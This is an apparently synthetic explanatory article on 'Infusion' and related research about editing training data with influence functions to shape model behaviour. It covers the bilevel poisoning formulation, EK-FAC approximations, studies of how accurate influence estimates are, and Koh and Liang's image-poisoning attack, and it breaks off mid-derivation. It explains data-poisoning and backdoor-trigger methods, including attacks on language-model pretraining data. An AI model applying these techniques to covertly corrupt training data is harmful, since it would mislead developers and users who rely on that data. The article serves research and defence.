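# Infusion and the targeted editing of training data to shape model behaviour

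## What does it mean to shape a model by editing its training data?

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from the examples it trains on, so whoever can change the examples has some control over the behaviour. Targeted editing of training data is an attempt to make that control precise. Someone picks a behaviour, works out which existing examples to alter and how, and trains a model on the altered set. They choose the edits using derivatives, which measure how fast the behaviour would change as an example changes.

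Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, tried this on a small image classifier. They trained it on 45,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They then tried to make it label a photograph of a car, from outside the training set, as a ship. They changed the pixels of 100 training pictures too faintly to notice and left the labels as they were, so the classifier was never shown a car labelled "ship". They swapped the altered pictures in for the originals and repeated the last stretch of training. Over 2,000 runs with different photographs and target classes, the classifier's top answer switched to the target in 547; in the others, the target class only gained probability.

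### What happens in training

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Training means adjusting these parameters. For each training example z, the loss L(z, θ) measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. For a picture of a frog, the loss is high when the network gives "frog" a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved a little. Each training step computes the gradient on a handful of examples and moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. A full run repeats this thousands of times or more.

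Language models are usually trained in two stages. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses a huge body of general text, with the loss measuring how well the model predicts what comes next. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained parameters with a smaller, more specific dataset, often pairs of an instruction and a good response. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which may become "un", "believe" and "able". For each token, the model stores an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations.

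### A problem on two levels

A training run can be described as a function A that takes a dataset D and returns trained parameters θ = A(D). A includes everything about the run except the data, such as the architecture, the step size, the order of the examples and the random starting point. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup for training choices of all kinds. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) states the condition that all randomness stays fixed, so that the same data always give the same parameters. Otherwise two trained models could differ just because their data were shuffled differently.

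The wanted behaviour also has to be expressed as a number. A measurement function f takes the model's parameters and returns that number, for example the probability of "ship" for the car photograph. The function must be differentiable, meaning that it has a slope to follow as the parameters change. The probability of an answer meets this requirement, but accuracy does not, because it stays constant until an answer flips and then jumps.

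Chaining the two functions gives f(A(D)), with data going in and a measure of behaviour coming out. For a training set of n examples, where δᵢ is the edit to example zᵢ, the editor's problem is then

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} \; f\big(A(\{z_1+\delta_1,\dots,z_n+\delta_n\})\big)$$

$$\text{with at most } K \text{ of the } \delta_i \text{ different from zero, and } \|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon \text{ for each.}$$

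The budget K limits how many examples may change, and the budget ε limits how much each one may change. For images, the size of a change, ‖δ‖, is often the largest change to any single pixel value.

Specialists call this a bilevel problem, because training is itself an optimisation. It looks for parameters with a low loss on whatever data it receives:

$$A(\{z_i+\delta_i\}) \approx \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i+\delta_i,\theta)$$

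That line does not include the measurement f. The editor works on the upper level and does not change θ directly, so they can affect f only through somebody's training run, which optimizes a different objective. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes data poisoning in general as a problem of this form, and the practical methods as heuristics for solving it.

Without the budgets the task would be trivial, because one could discard the 45,000 pictures and train on copies of the car labelled "ship". Different goals call for different budgets. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, wanted to spoil image classifiers altogether. They limited each edit to 8 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values but altered every picture, and they report that altering only part of a dataset cannot lower accuracy by much. Rosser and colleagues wanted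 one wrong answer about one photograph and edited about 0.2% of the pictures.

Finding the best edits by trying each option and retraining is impractical, because there are about 10³⁰⁷ ways to choose 100 pictures out of 45,000, even before deciding how to change them. Measuring the slope of f in every direction and following it uphill is nearly as impractical if each measurement requires retraining. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so 100 pictures contain 307,200, and testing a small change to each number would take 307,200 training runs for one step uphill. The problem is worse for language models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of its runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. That is more than two years on a single chip, for a model of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small.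 Most methods in this field therefore estimate the slope of f without a training run for each candidate edit. Influence functions, which Infusion uses, estimate it from one trained model.

### Kinds of intervention

Small edits are one option among several for changing D so that f(A(D)) goes up.

| Intervention | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, including removal | How much an example counts in the loss | Count one ship picture twice, or drop it |
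| Small continuous edit | The numbers inside an example, slightly | Shift the pixels of a ship picture by amounts nobody would see |
| Rewriting | The content of an example, openly | Keep a question and replace its confident answer with "I don't know" |
| Insertion | The list of examples, which grows | Add the car photograph with the label "ship" |
| Generation | The source of the examples | Train a text generator until its articles push a model the wanted way |

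Reweighting, which has the neatest mathematics, gives each example a weight wᵢ, normally 1, that multiplies its loss. Chen and colleagues describe a whole training set as a vector of such weights. Setting a weight to zero removes the example, but no weight can change what an example teaches. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. A fine-tuning example with double weight still has its old response, while a new response changes the gradient that the example contributes. Their method singled out one example that asked whether two pieces of music were similar and gave a plausible but waffling answer. Rewriting replaces that answer with an admission of ignorance. A small continuous edit also changes the gradient, but only a little, because ε limits the size of the edit. For rewriting, K is usually the only budget.

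Insertion and generation can overlap. Tice and colleagues had language models write nearly 15 million documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, then inserted them into pretraining data at about 1% of the total. The useful distinction is whether f steers the writing. Tice and colleagues chose the themes themselves and prompted the models to write about them. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduced Dataset Policy Gradient (DPG), in which the generator learns what to write from rewards computed from f.

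### Why pixels have useful derivatives and words do not

A pixel value can change from 0.50 to 0.51, or only to 0.501, and the result is still an image. The loss shifts slightly each time, and as the change in the pixel shrinks, the ratio of the change in loss to the change in pixel value approaches the derivative. This derivative applies to the same image that someone will store and train on.

Tokens have no such neighbours. A token is an entry in a list (50,257 entries long in the small language model that Rosser and colleagues used), and its position in the list is arbitrary. There are no intermediate values between "bee" and "cat", so a token can't be changed gradually. The smallest possible change is to substitute another token, as *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) points out.

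An editor can compute a change to a text's embeddings just as to an image's pixels, because embeddings are lists of numbers and f has a derivative with respect to them. The difficulty is turning the altered embeddings back into text. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) made small changes to the embeddings of input texts, then looked up the nearest real token to each result. In every task this returned the original tokens, so small edits of this kind are lost in the conversion to text. A larger edit may land in a part of the embedding space that, according to *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), does not map cleanly to any meaningful token. Someone who controls the training code can feed the altered embeddings directly into the model, but someone who controls only the documents has to choose actual words, and the derivative is at best a hint about which ones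 to choose.

Thrush and colleagues use this distinction to sort the research. They group Infusion with work that perturbs differentiable training data, such as existing images, while their own work generates discrete text from scratch. The division is a little rough, since Rosser and colleagues also edited text, though with much weaker results. Discrete text also has a weight that can be differentiated. A paragraph is either in the training set or not, but its weight wᵢ can take any value, as an image's can. Engstrom and colleagues use these weights to get a gradient for the choice among examples. DPG uses them too, rewarding each generated text with the derivative of f with respect to that text's weight.

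### Attribution and its reverse

Many of these tools come from training data attribution, the study of which training examples caused a given behaviour. Chen and colleagues frame attribution as a counterfactual question about how some measurement f of the model would have changed if the same model had been trained on a different dataset. Editing is the inverse problem, because the editor starts with a desired change in f and has to find the data that would produce it.

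Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, make the reversal explicit with linear algebra. Let dh be a shift in the mix of training data, and dμ the resulting shift in a set of measurements of the model's internal structure. For small shifts, dμ = χ dh, where the matrix χ records how strongly each measurement responds to each kind of data. This equation predicts the effect of a change in the data. To steer the model, one chooses the desired dμ and solves for the data shift, dh = χ⁺ dμ. Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that gives the smallest dh that produces the desired dμ.

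Two features of this solution carry over to other methods. First, many changes to the data can produce the same behaviour, so a method needs a way to choose among them. Wang and Murfet choose the smallest change, and Infusion's budgets narrow the choice. Second, some targets are out of reach, because reweighting the data can't move a measurement if none of the available shifts in the data affects it.

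An editor needs more than accurate attribution. Attribution ranks examples by the effect they had in their original form, during the training that took place, but an editor needs to know what effect they would have in a form that does not exist yet. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that an example that strongly shaped a model in earlier training is not necessarily a good choice for further training.

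### Who would use it

USCC defines data poisoning by intent, as the deliberate corruption of training data to make an AI system perform poorly or behave incorrectly. The two-level problem is the same whatever the intent, though users differ in their f, their budgets, and how much they know about A.

An attacker knows A only roughly. Rosser and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter 100 to 200 documents in a pretraining collection and has a similar model to compute on and a representative sample of the data. The attacker cannot control the order of the documents or any later fine-tuning.

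A data owner may want to spoil a model that someone trains on their data without permission. Liu and colleagues consider an artist or a person posting photographs, and f is then the error of the scraper's model on new pictures. (They call the owner the defender and the scraper the attacker, the reverse of the usual roles in work on poisoning.) Companies that sell access to language models have a similar concern, because rivals can train on the models' answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the reasoning in these answers so that the answers stay correct but make poor training data. The company controls only its own text, and cannot choose the questions, add examples or influence the rival's training.

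The developer of a model has the most freedom to edit its training data. Developers know A exactly, can change any example, and need not hide anything, so they have much less reason to keep each edit small. Tice and colleagues, working with this freedom, added documents about well-behaved AI systems and cut the share of test questions on which their model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 9%. They did this without computing any derivatives of behaviour with respect to data. A developer who can do the same would use small calculated edits only if they turned out to be cheaper or more precise.

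## How can the effect of an edit be predicted without retraining?

Influence functions predict the effect of an edit from a single trained model. They come from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. The derivation below follows the one Rosser and colleagues give for Infusion.

### From extra weight to an edit

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples. The gradient of the average loss is then zero, because otherwise a small step would lower the loss further. Now give one example z a little extra weight u:

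$$\theta(u)=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta')+u\,L(z,\theta')$$

The extra term adds u∇θL(z, θ) to the gradient, so θ is no longer the minimum, and the parameters have to move by some Δθ until the gradient is zero again. The distance depends on how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The Hessian matrix H records this: it holds the second derivatives of the average loss, one for each pair of parameters, and a move of Δθ changes the gradient by about HΔθ. The two changes must cancel:

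$$H\,\Delta\theta+u\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\approx 0\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta\theta\approx -u\,H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

The inverse Hessian converts the example's gradient into a change in the parameters. Where the loss curves steeply, a small change is enough to offset the gradient, but where the loss is nearly flat, the same gradient requires a much larger one.

Every example already has weight 1/n in the average, so u = 1/n amounts to adding a second copy of z, and u = −1/n to removing it. An edit does both at once, removing z and adding z + δ:

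$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\big[\nabla_\theta L(z+\delta,\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\big]$$

So far δ can be any size, as long as n is large enough that one example carries little weight. If δ is also small, the difference between the two gradients is roughly proportional to it, which gives the formula that Infusion uses:

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\big[\nabla_z\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\big]\,\delta,\qquad \Delta f\approx\nabla_\theta f(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

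The mixed derivative ∇z∇θL is a table with a row for each parameter and a column for each number in the example (3,072 columns for a CIFAR-10 picture). Each entry is the rate at which one parameter's gradient changes as one pixel value changes. The second formula converts the change in the parameters into a change in the measured behaviour.

### A worked example

An example is the one-parameter model y = θx, fitted by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2). The loss on each point is ½(θx − y)², and the best slope is θ = Σxy/Σx² = 11/14, or about 0.786. The line passes below the first two points and above the third.

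Now move the third input from 3 to 3 + δ and leave its y at 2. The gradient of one point's loss is x(θx − y). Differentiating again with respect to θ gives x², whose average over the three points is H = 14/3. Differentiating the gradient with respect to x gives the mixed derivative, 2θx − y, which is 19/7 at the third point. Therefore

$$\Delta\theta\approx-\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{14}\cdot\frac{19}{7}\,\delta\approx-0.194\,\delta$$

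With a model this small, it is easy to refit the line and check.

| Move of the third input, δ | Predicted change in θ | True change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0194 | −0.0191 |
| 1 | −0.194 | −0.167 |
| −0.1 | +0.0194 | +0.0197 |
| −1 | +0.194 | +0.214 |
| −3 | +0.582 | +0.214 |

Let f be the model's prediction at x = 5, which is 5θ and starts at 3.93. Its slope with respect to θ is 5, so Δf ≈ −0.969δ, and moving the third input to the left should raise f. Moving it one unit left puts the point at (2, 2), so all three points lie on the line y = x and f rises to exactly 5. The actual gain is 1.07, compared with a predicted gain of 0.97.

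f peaks at about 5.85, when the third input is near 0.85, and falls back to 5 when that input reaches 0, whereas the formula predicts a continued rise of 0.97 for every further unit of change. Limiting the size of δ therefore keeps the edit within the range where the prediction is useful, in addition to any benefit for concealment.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with a million parameters has a trillion entries, and a large language model's Hessian is too big to store or invert. Infusion relies on several substitutions, most of which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail.

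They start by replacing H with the Gauss–Newton matrix, G. It keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs, but treats the outputs as if they changed in straight lines as the parameters change:

$$G=\text{average over examples of } J^{\top}H_{y}J$$

Here J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_y holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the worked example, the outputs are linear in θ, so G and H are equal. For the usual losses, G never has negative curvature. The true Hessian of a network often does, so the loss curves downward in some directions and the parameters are not at a local minimum. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) reports a curvature of about −5 in the worst direction for an image classifier.

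G can still be completely flat in some directions, where its inverse would be infinite. Damping avoids this by adding a small constant λ to the curvature in every direction, giving G + λI. A direction with curvature g then responds to a push in proportion to 1/(g + λ). *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (Lyu, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off in choosing λ. If λ is too small, a tiny gradient along a nearly flat direction produces a huge predicted movement. A larger λ stabilises the calculation but biases the result. Rosser and colleagues used λ = 10⁻⁸ for their image classifier.

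G + λI is still as big as H. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes it manageable by exploiting the structure of a network's layers. It ignores all entries of G that link parameters in different layers, leaving one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient for the weight that joins input i to output j is the product of two numbers, the activation arriving at i and the gradient arriving back at j. The older method K-FAC therefore approximates the layer's block with two much smaller matrices:

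$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S$$

A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, S does the same for the gradients at its outputs, and the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The product would equal the layer's block of G exactly if activations and gradients were independent. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,656 weights, counting one constant term per output. Its block of G has about 69 billion entries, while A and S together have about half a million.

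The eigenvectors of A and S define perpendicular directions for the layer's weights, in which the approximate block becomes diagonal. K-FAC gets the curvature along each direction by multiplying an eigenvalue of A by an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but re-estimates the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. It computes these gradients using labels sampled from the model's own output probabilities instead of the true labels. Multiplying a vector by (G + λI)⁻¹ then means rotating it into these directions, dividing each component by its curvature plus λ, and rotating it back.

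Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous largest was a vision model with 300 million. The older iterative solver, LiSSA, often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster, though they applied it only to the fully connected layers of their models.

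The last saving comes from the order of multiplication. Written out in full, the predicted change in f is

$$\Delta f\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[\nabla_z\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

The first two factors after 1/n do not involve the example z at all. An editor can multiply them once to get a vector v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇θf, which has one entry per parameter, and reuse it for every example in the training set. For each example, the inner product ⟨∇θL(z, θ), v⟩ is a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the data gives the slope of f for every pixel:

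$$\nabla_\delta f=-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_z\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),\,v\big\rangle$$

Ordinary deep learning software can compute this without building the table of mixed derivatives. In the worked example, v is (3/14) × 5, or about 1.07, which gives slopes of −0.20, −0.41 and −0.97 for the three inputs. The third slope is the steepest, so an editor who may move only one input by a fixed distance should choose the third. Infusion uses the inner product itself to choose which examples to edit, then edits them by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the slope. If the objective f changes, only v needs to be replaced.

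### What the formula assumes

The line-fitting model has one minimum and reaches it exactly. A neural network usually has many minima, and developers often stop training before it reaches any of them, either to save money or to avoid overfitting. The formula also leaves out the step size, the order of the examples and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), although all of them help to determine which parameters a real run produces.

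The formula also assumes that the change to the data is small. Removing the third point from the worked example is a large change because it removes a third of the data. The formula predicts that the slope will rise by 0.077, but the true rise is 0.214. Lyu and colleagues use a variant that computes the Hessian on the altered dataset instead of the original. This variant gives exactly 0.214 here because the loss is quadratic, but it would still be approximate for a network.

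Edits made together can also interact, which makes their combined effect harder to predict. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), the standard estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, so it can't capture these interactions. They appear even with three points. Moving the second input half a unit to the left raises the slope by 0.031, and moving the third by the same amount raises it by 0.103. Moving both raises it by 0.162, a fifth more than the sum. Infusion edits 100 examples together and adds up the predictions, although each example carries far less weight than each point does in a fit to three.

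Most tests of accuracy have involved removing or reweighting examples, not editing them. They are still relevant because the formula for edits contains the same inverse Hessian, so errors in it also affect predictions about edits.

### What influence functions really estimate

By 2022 several groups had found that influence functions poorly predicted the results of retraining neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) investigated why. They trained several kinds of network, removed one random training example at a time, 20 times for each network, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the actual change. They measured the actual change both by retraining from the original starting point and by continuing training from the trained parameters. For classifiers of handwritten digits, the correlations with the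 influence estimates were as follows.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The first two columns are close to useless as predictions. The third compares the same estimates with a different quantity, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. With the extra weight u again on example z, it is

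$$\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta',\theta)+u\,L(z,\theta')+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

Dᵢ, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the new outputs on example i have moved from those of the trained model. The last term penalises distance from the trained parameters, and its λ is the damping constant. The minimum shows where the parameters would go if z had slightly more weight and the model otherwise stayed close to its present predictions and parameters. When u = 0, the trained model is the minimum whether or not training had converged, so the derivation no longer needs to assume convergence. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the damped Gauss–Newton formula is exact for this quantity but only approximate for the classical one. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also switches to this version because the original performs poorly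 in practice.

Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to five sources. Three arise because the estimate and the retrained result are different quantities: retraining begins from a different starting point, has no damping to hold the parameters in place, and keeps improving a model that had not converged. The other two are errors in the estimate, from assuming a linear response and from approximating the matrix inverse. For most networks, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the other differences, but the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more examples at once.

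They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, and that these estimates are good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. They also argue that influence functions may be more useful than retraining when a model has not fully converged, because much of what retraining changes in such a model is unrelated to the removed example. This argument is reasonable for someone diagnosing a model, but it helps someone editing training data less, because people will use the model that a real training run produces, including those unrelated changes.

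### How long the predictions hold

Schioppa and colleagues asked what happens to the predictions as training continues. They examined five assumptions behind influence functions and found ways around four, including the assumption that the loss has a single minimum. The fifth is that a small change in the data leads to a proportionally small change in the parameters. They proved a bound on the distance between two runs that differ only by an extra weight u on some data:

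$$\|\theta_T(u)-\theta_T(0)\|\;\le\;C\,u\,s\,\big(1+e^{2as}\big)$$

Here s is the sum of the step sizes over all T training steps, and C and a are constants that depend on the loss. The bound allows the two runs to separate exponentially, which would soon make a straight-line estimate fail, but it does not show that this happens. The researchers therefore measured the separation on BERT, a language model they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They held the order of the examples and all other randomness fixed, and the distance between the runs still grew exponentially in both cases.

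Schioppa and colleagues then reduced the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked how well the influence scores predicted the changes in loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed near zero. For the image classifier, it started lower and declined steadily. Accounting for BERT's optimiser in the scores made the predictions worse. They conclude that influence functions can predict only the effect of a limited amount of further training, and that retraining from scratch is the wrong way to test them.

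Within that limit, they also used them to correct wrong predictions. For each one, they relabelled the 50 training examples that contributed most to it and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked much better than relabelling random examples, but for the image classifier it worked only about 2% better.

Their results are compatible with those of Bae and colleagues. The proximal Bregman response keeps the model near its current state, whereas ordinary training lets it drift. Infusion's standard image test repeats only the last of ten passes through the data, so its conditions are fairly close to those under which the estimate should work. When Rosser and colleagues retrained for longer, up to all ten passes from scratch, their edits generally had less effect.

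### Tests on language models

Measuring the true effect of a single training example takes a lot of compute even for a small language model, because random variation between runs can hide the effect. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that removes 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and averages over 50 random seeds, which takes 2,550 training runs of GPT-2. Many researchers therefore check instead whether the examples with the highest influence scores are the ones that ought to matter, which takes less compute.

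Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. In one task, they mixed harmful examples into harmless data, prompted the fine-tuned model to produce a harmful response, and checked whether the top-ranked training example was harmful. They compared three influence methods (LiSSA, a faster approximation called DataInf, and a version with no Hessian) with RepSim, which looks for training examples that the model represents internally in a similar way.

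When half the data was harmful, the influence methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama 2. When only 8% was harmful, they were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, while RepSim was right 97.7% of the time. A second task was to match a test question to training examples of the same class. On Llama 2, the influence methods scored 27% to 33% for sentences expressing emotions and RepSim scored 88.5%, but every method scored at least 98% on simple arithmetic problems. In a third task, the training data contained trigger phrases that set off harmful responses, and the task was to find examples with the same trigger as the test prompt. With five different triggers in the data, the influence methods scored 26% to 43% on Llama 2 and RepSim scored 100%.

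Li and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that damping can be much larger than the curvature of a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which makes (H + λI)⁻¹ nearly the same in every direction, so the Hessian contributes nothing. Consistent with this, LiSSA and the version without a Hessian had identical accuracy at all three proportions in the harmful-data task on Mistral. The second is that the scores are unstable because it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The third, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters do not correspond to changes in behaviour. Harmful fine-tuning raised the rate of successful attacks on Llama 2 by about 91 percentage points and harmless fine-tuning raised it by 0.24, yet both moved the parameters the same distance.

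This third argument is weaker than it looks, because the formula for Δf uses the direction of the parameter change as well as its size, and two changes of the same size can have very different effects on f. The poor rankings are harder to dismiss, but Li and colleagues did not test EK-FAC. Their test also compares the rankings with expectations about which individual examples matter, and does not measure the effect of removing each one.

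Implementation details may explain part of the failure. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, point out that Li and colleagues averaged the scores over all layers, which lets opposing contributions cancel. Vitel and Chhabra tested four language models on eight language-understanding tasks with deliberately corrupted training data. They computed scores for separate groups of layers, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, and retrained. The middle attention layers identified harmful examples better than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended. Combining the layers' scores by rank or by vote often worked better than averaging them.

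Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test that included K-FAC. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained one model on all the data and another with every sentence containing the pattern removed. They kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, which is much stronger evidence than intuition that the correct answers depended on the removed sentences. They then counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences contained the pattern.

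The share depended heavily on the pattern. It reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. Many of the apparent misses were still relevant, since a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn the reflexive. K-FAC did best on all four patterns and the method with no curvature correction was the weakest overall, so the correction helped in these fully trained models, unlike in Li and colleagues' LoRA experiments. The extra eigenvalue step that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC brought no clear improvement.

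Facts were harder to trace, with at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioning both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two. Removing the sentences that supported the facts had also lowered accuracy on them by less than four percentage points, so the models had evidently learned much of this from other text. An editor who wants to change a model's answers about Paris would get a list of sentences that mostly don't mention the fact.

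## How does Infusion edit images, and how well does it work?

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions into deep learning and also used them to edit training images. Koh and Liang took one test photograph at a time and looked for an invisible change to the training images that would make a classifier of dogs and fish get that photograph wrong. A 2012 attack on a simpler classifier had used equivalent mathematics, but it had to make visible changes to its training images.

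### An attack on dogs and fish

Koh and Liang started from Inception v3, a large pretrained image network. They froze every layer except the last and trained that layer on 900 dog images and 900 fish images. The frozen layers turn each image into a list of features, so this training was logistic regression on those features. Logistic regression has a single minimum, so the assumptions behind the influence formula hold far better than they do when every layer is trained.

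For each test photograph, the method computed how the loss on that photograph would respond to changes in each pixel of a chosen training picture. It moved every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raised the loss, brought any pixel that had changed too much back within the allowed range, and retrained the classifier's last layer. It repeated these steps 100 times. Because there were only two classes, a high enough loss on a photograph of a dog meant that the classifier labelled it "fish".

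The classifier had originally labelled 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately.

| Training pictures edited | Share of the 1,800 | Test photographs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 335 (57%) |
| 2 | 0.11% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.56% | All but one |

Each photograph had its own edited training set, so no single dataset caused all these errors. Koh and Liang also tried to cause several errors at once by raising the average loss over 30 photographs of the same dog. Editing one training picture flipped the classifier's predictions for 16 of them. That picture contained both a dog and a fish, and the classifier's confidence on it was 77%, the lowest for any training picture (the next lowest was 90%). They concluded that ambiguous and mislabelled pictures are good targets because their high loss gives them a lot of influence.

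The edits were extremely small. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and Koh and Liang required every edited value to round to the same whole number as before. Saving the edited picture as an ordinary image file would therefore erase the attack. Because the attack works only against someone who trains on the unrounded numbers, it is better evidence that the influence formula is accurate than that there is a practical threat.

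Measured in pixels, the change was less than 1% of the typical distance between a training picture and the average of its class, but measured in the features that reached the last layer, it was about as large as that distance. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained this kind of amplification for pictures that fool a trained classifier. Suppose a unit in a network computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average size of m. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the sum grows by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. They argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

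### What Infusion changed

Rosser and colleagues call this attack their most direct precedent and quote the 77% figure. They made the problem considerably harder.

| | Koh and Liang | Infusion |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 10 |
| Training pictures | 1,800 | 45,000 |
| Layers that train | The last one | All of them |
| Goal | The wrong answer | One particular wrong answer |
| Curvature | Products with the Hessian itself | EK-FAC approximation |
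| Pictures edited | 1, 2 or 10 | 100 |
| Retraining | After every step of the edit | Once, after all the edits |

Koh and Liang retrained the model 100 times per photograph, so they could adjust their edits each time using its true current parameters. Infusion computes all its edits from one snapshot of the model and tests them only at the end. This saves a lot of compute, since retraining at each of the 50 steps in its 2,000 image experiments would have required 100,000 retrainings, but it leaves errors in the influence estimate uncorrected.

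Training every layer adds to the difficulty because an edited image's features shift as the network retrains. With frozen layers, those features stay the same throughout training, so the editing method can rely on them. Koh and Liang also expected attacks to become harder as the training set grew, and Infusion's training set is 25 times larger than theirs.

### From one photograph to 100 edited pictures

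An Infusion run needs a trained classifier, a photograph and a target class. Rosser and colleagues used a small residual network, a standard design for image classifiers, and trained it for ten passes through the 45,000 pictures. The measurement function is the log-probability of the target class for the photograph:

$$f(\theta)=\log p_\theta(\text{target class}\mid\text{photograph})$$

They use EK-FAC to compute the vector v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇θf for this f, then give every training picture a score:

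$$I_f(z)=-\big\langle\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta),\,v\big\rangle$$

A positive score means that giving z more weight would raise f, as in Luo and colleagues' convention. Infusion edits the 100 pictures with the most negative scores. These pictures lower f the most, so removing them should raise it. If the photograph shows a car and the target is "ship", they probably include training pictures of similar-looking cars.

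Rosser and colleagues switch between two sign conventions when they describe the ranking. Their formula defines f as the average loss on the measurement examples, which an editor would want to lower. Taken literally, the formula would select the pictures that already support the target most. In words, they describe the opposite pictures, the ones whose removal would lower that loss. They probably intended the description in words, because they give it twice and it agrees with treating f as something to increase.

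Infusion then edits each of the 100 pictures separately, without changing the labels. Rosser and colleagues replace the originals with the edited versions, load the network as it was after the ninth pass, and rerun the tenth pass with the same optimiser state and learning schedule. The network processes 16 pictures per training step, so a pass takes about 2,800 steps, of which at most 100 include an edited picture.

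### What repeated steps add

Infusion's derivation treats f as a linear function of the edit, with a fixed slope for each pixel. The best edit then requires no search. If no pixel may move by more than ε, each one should move by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

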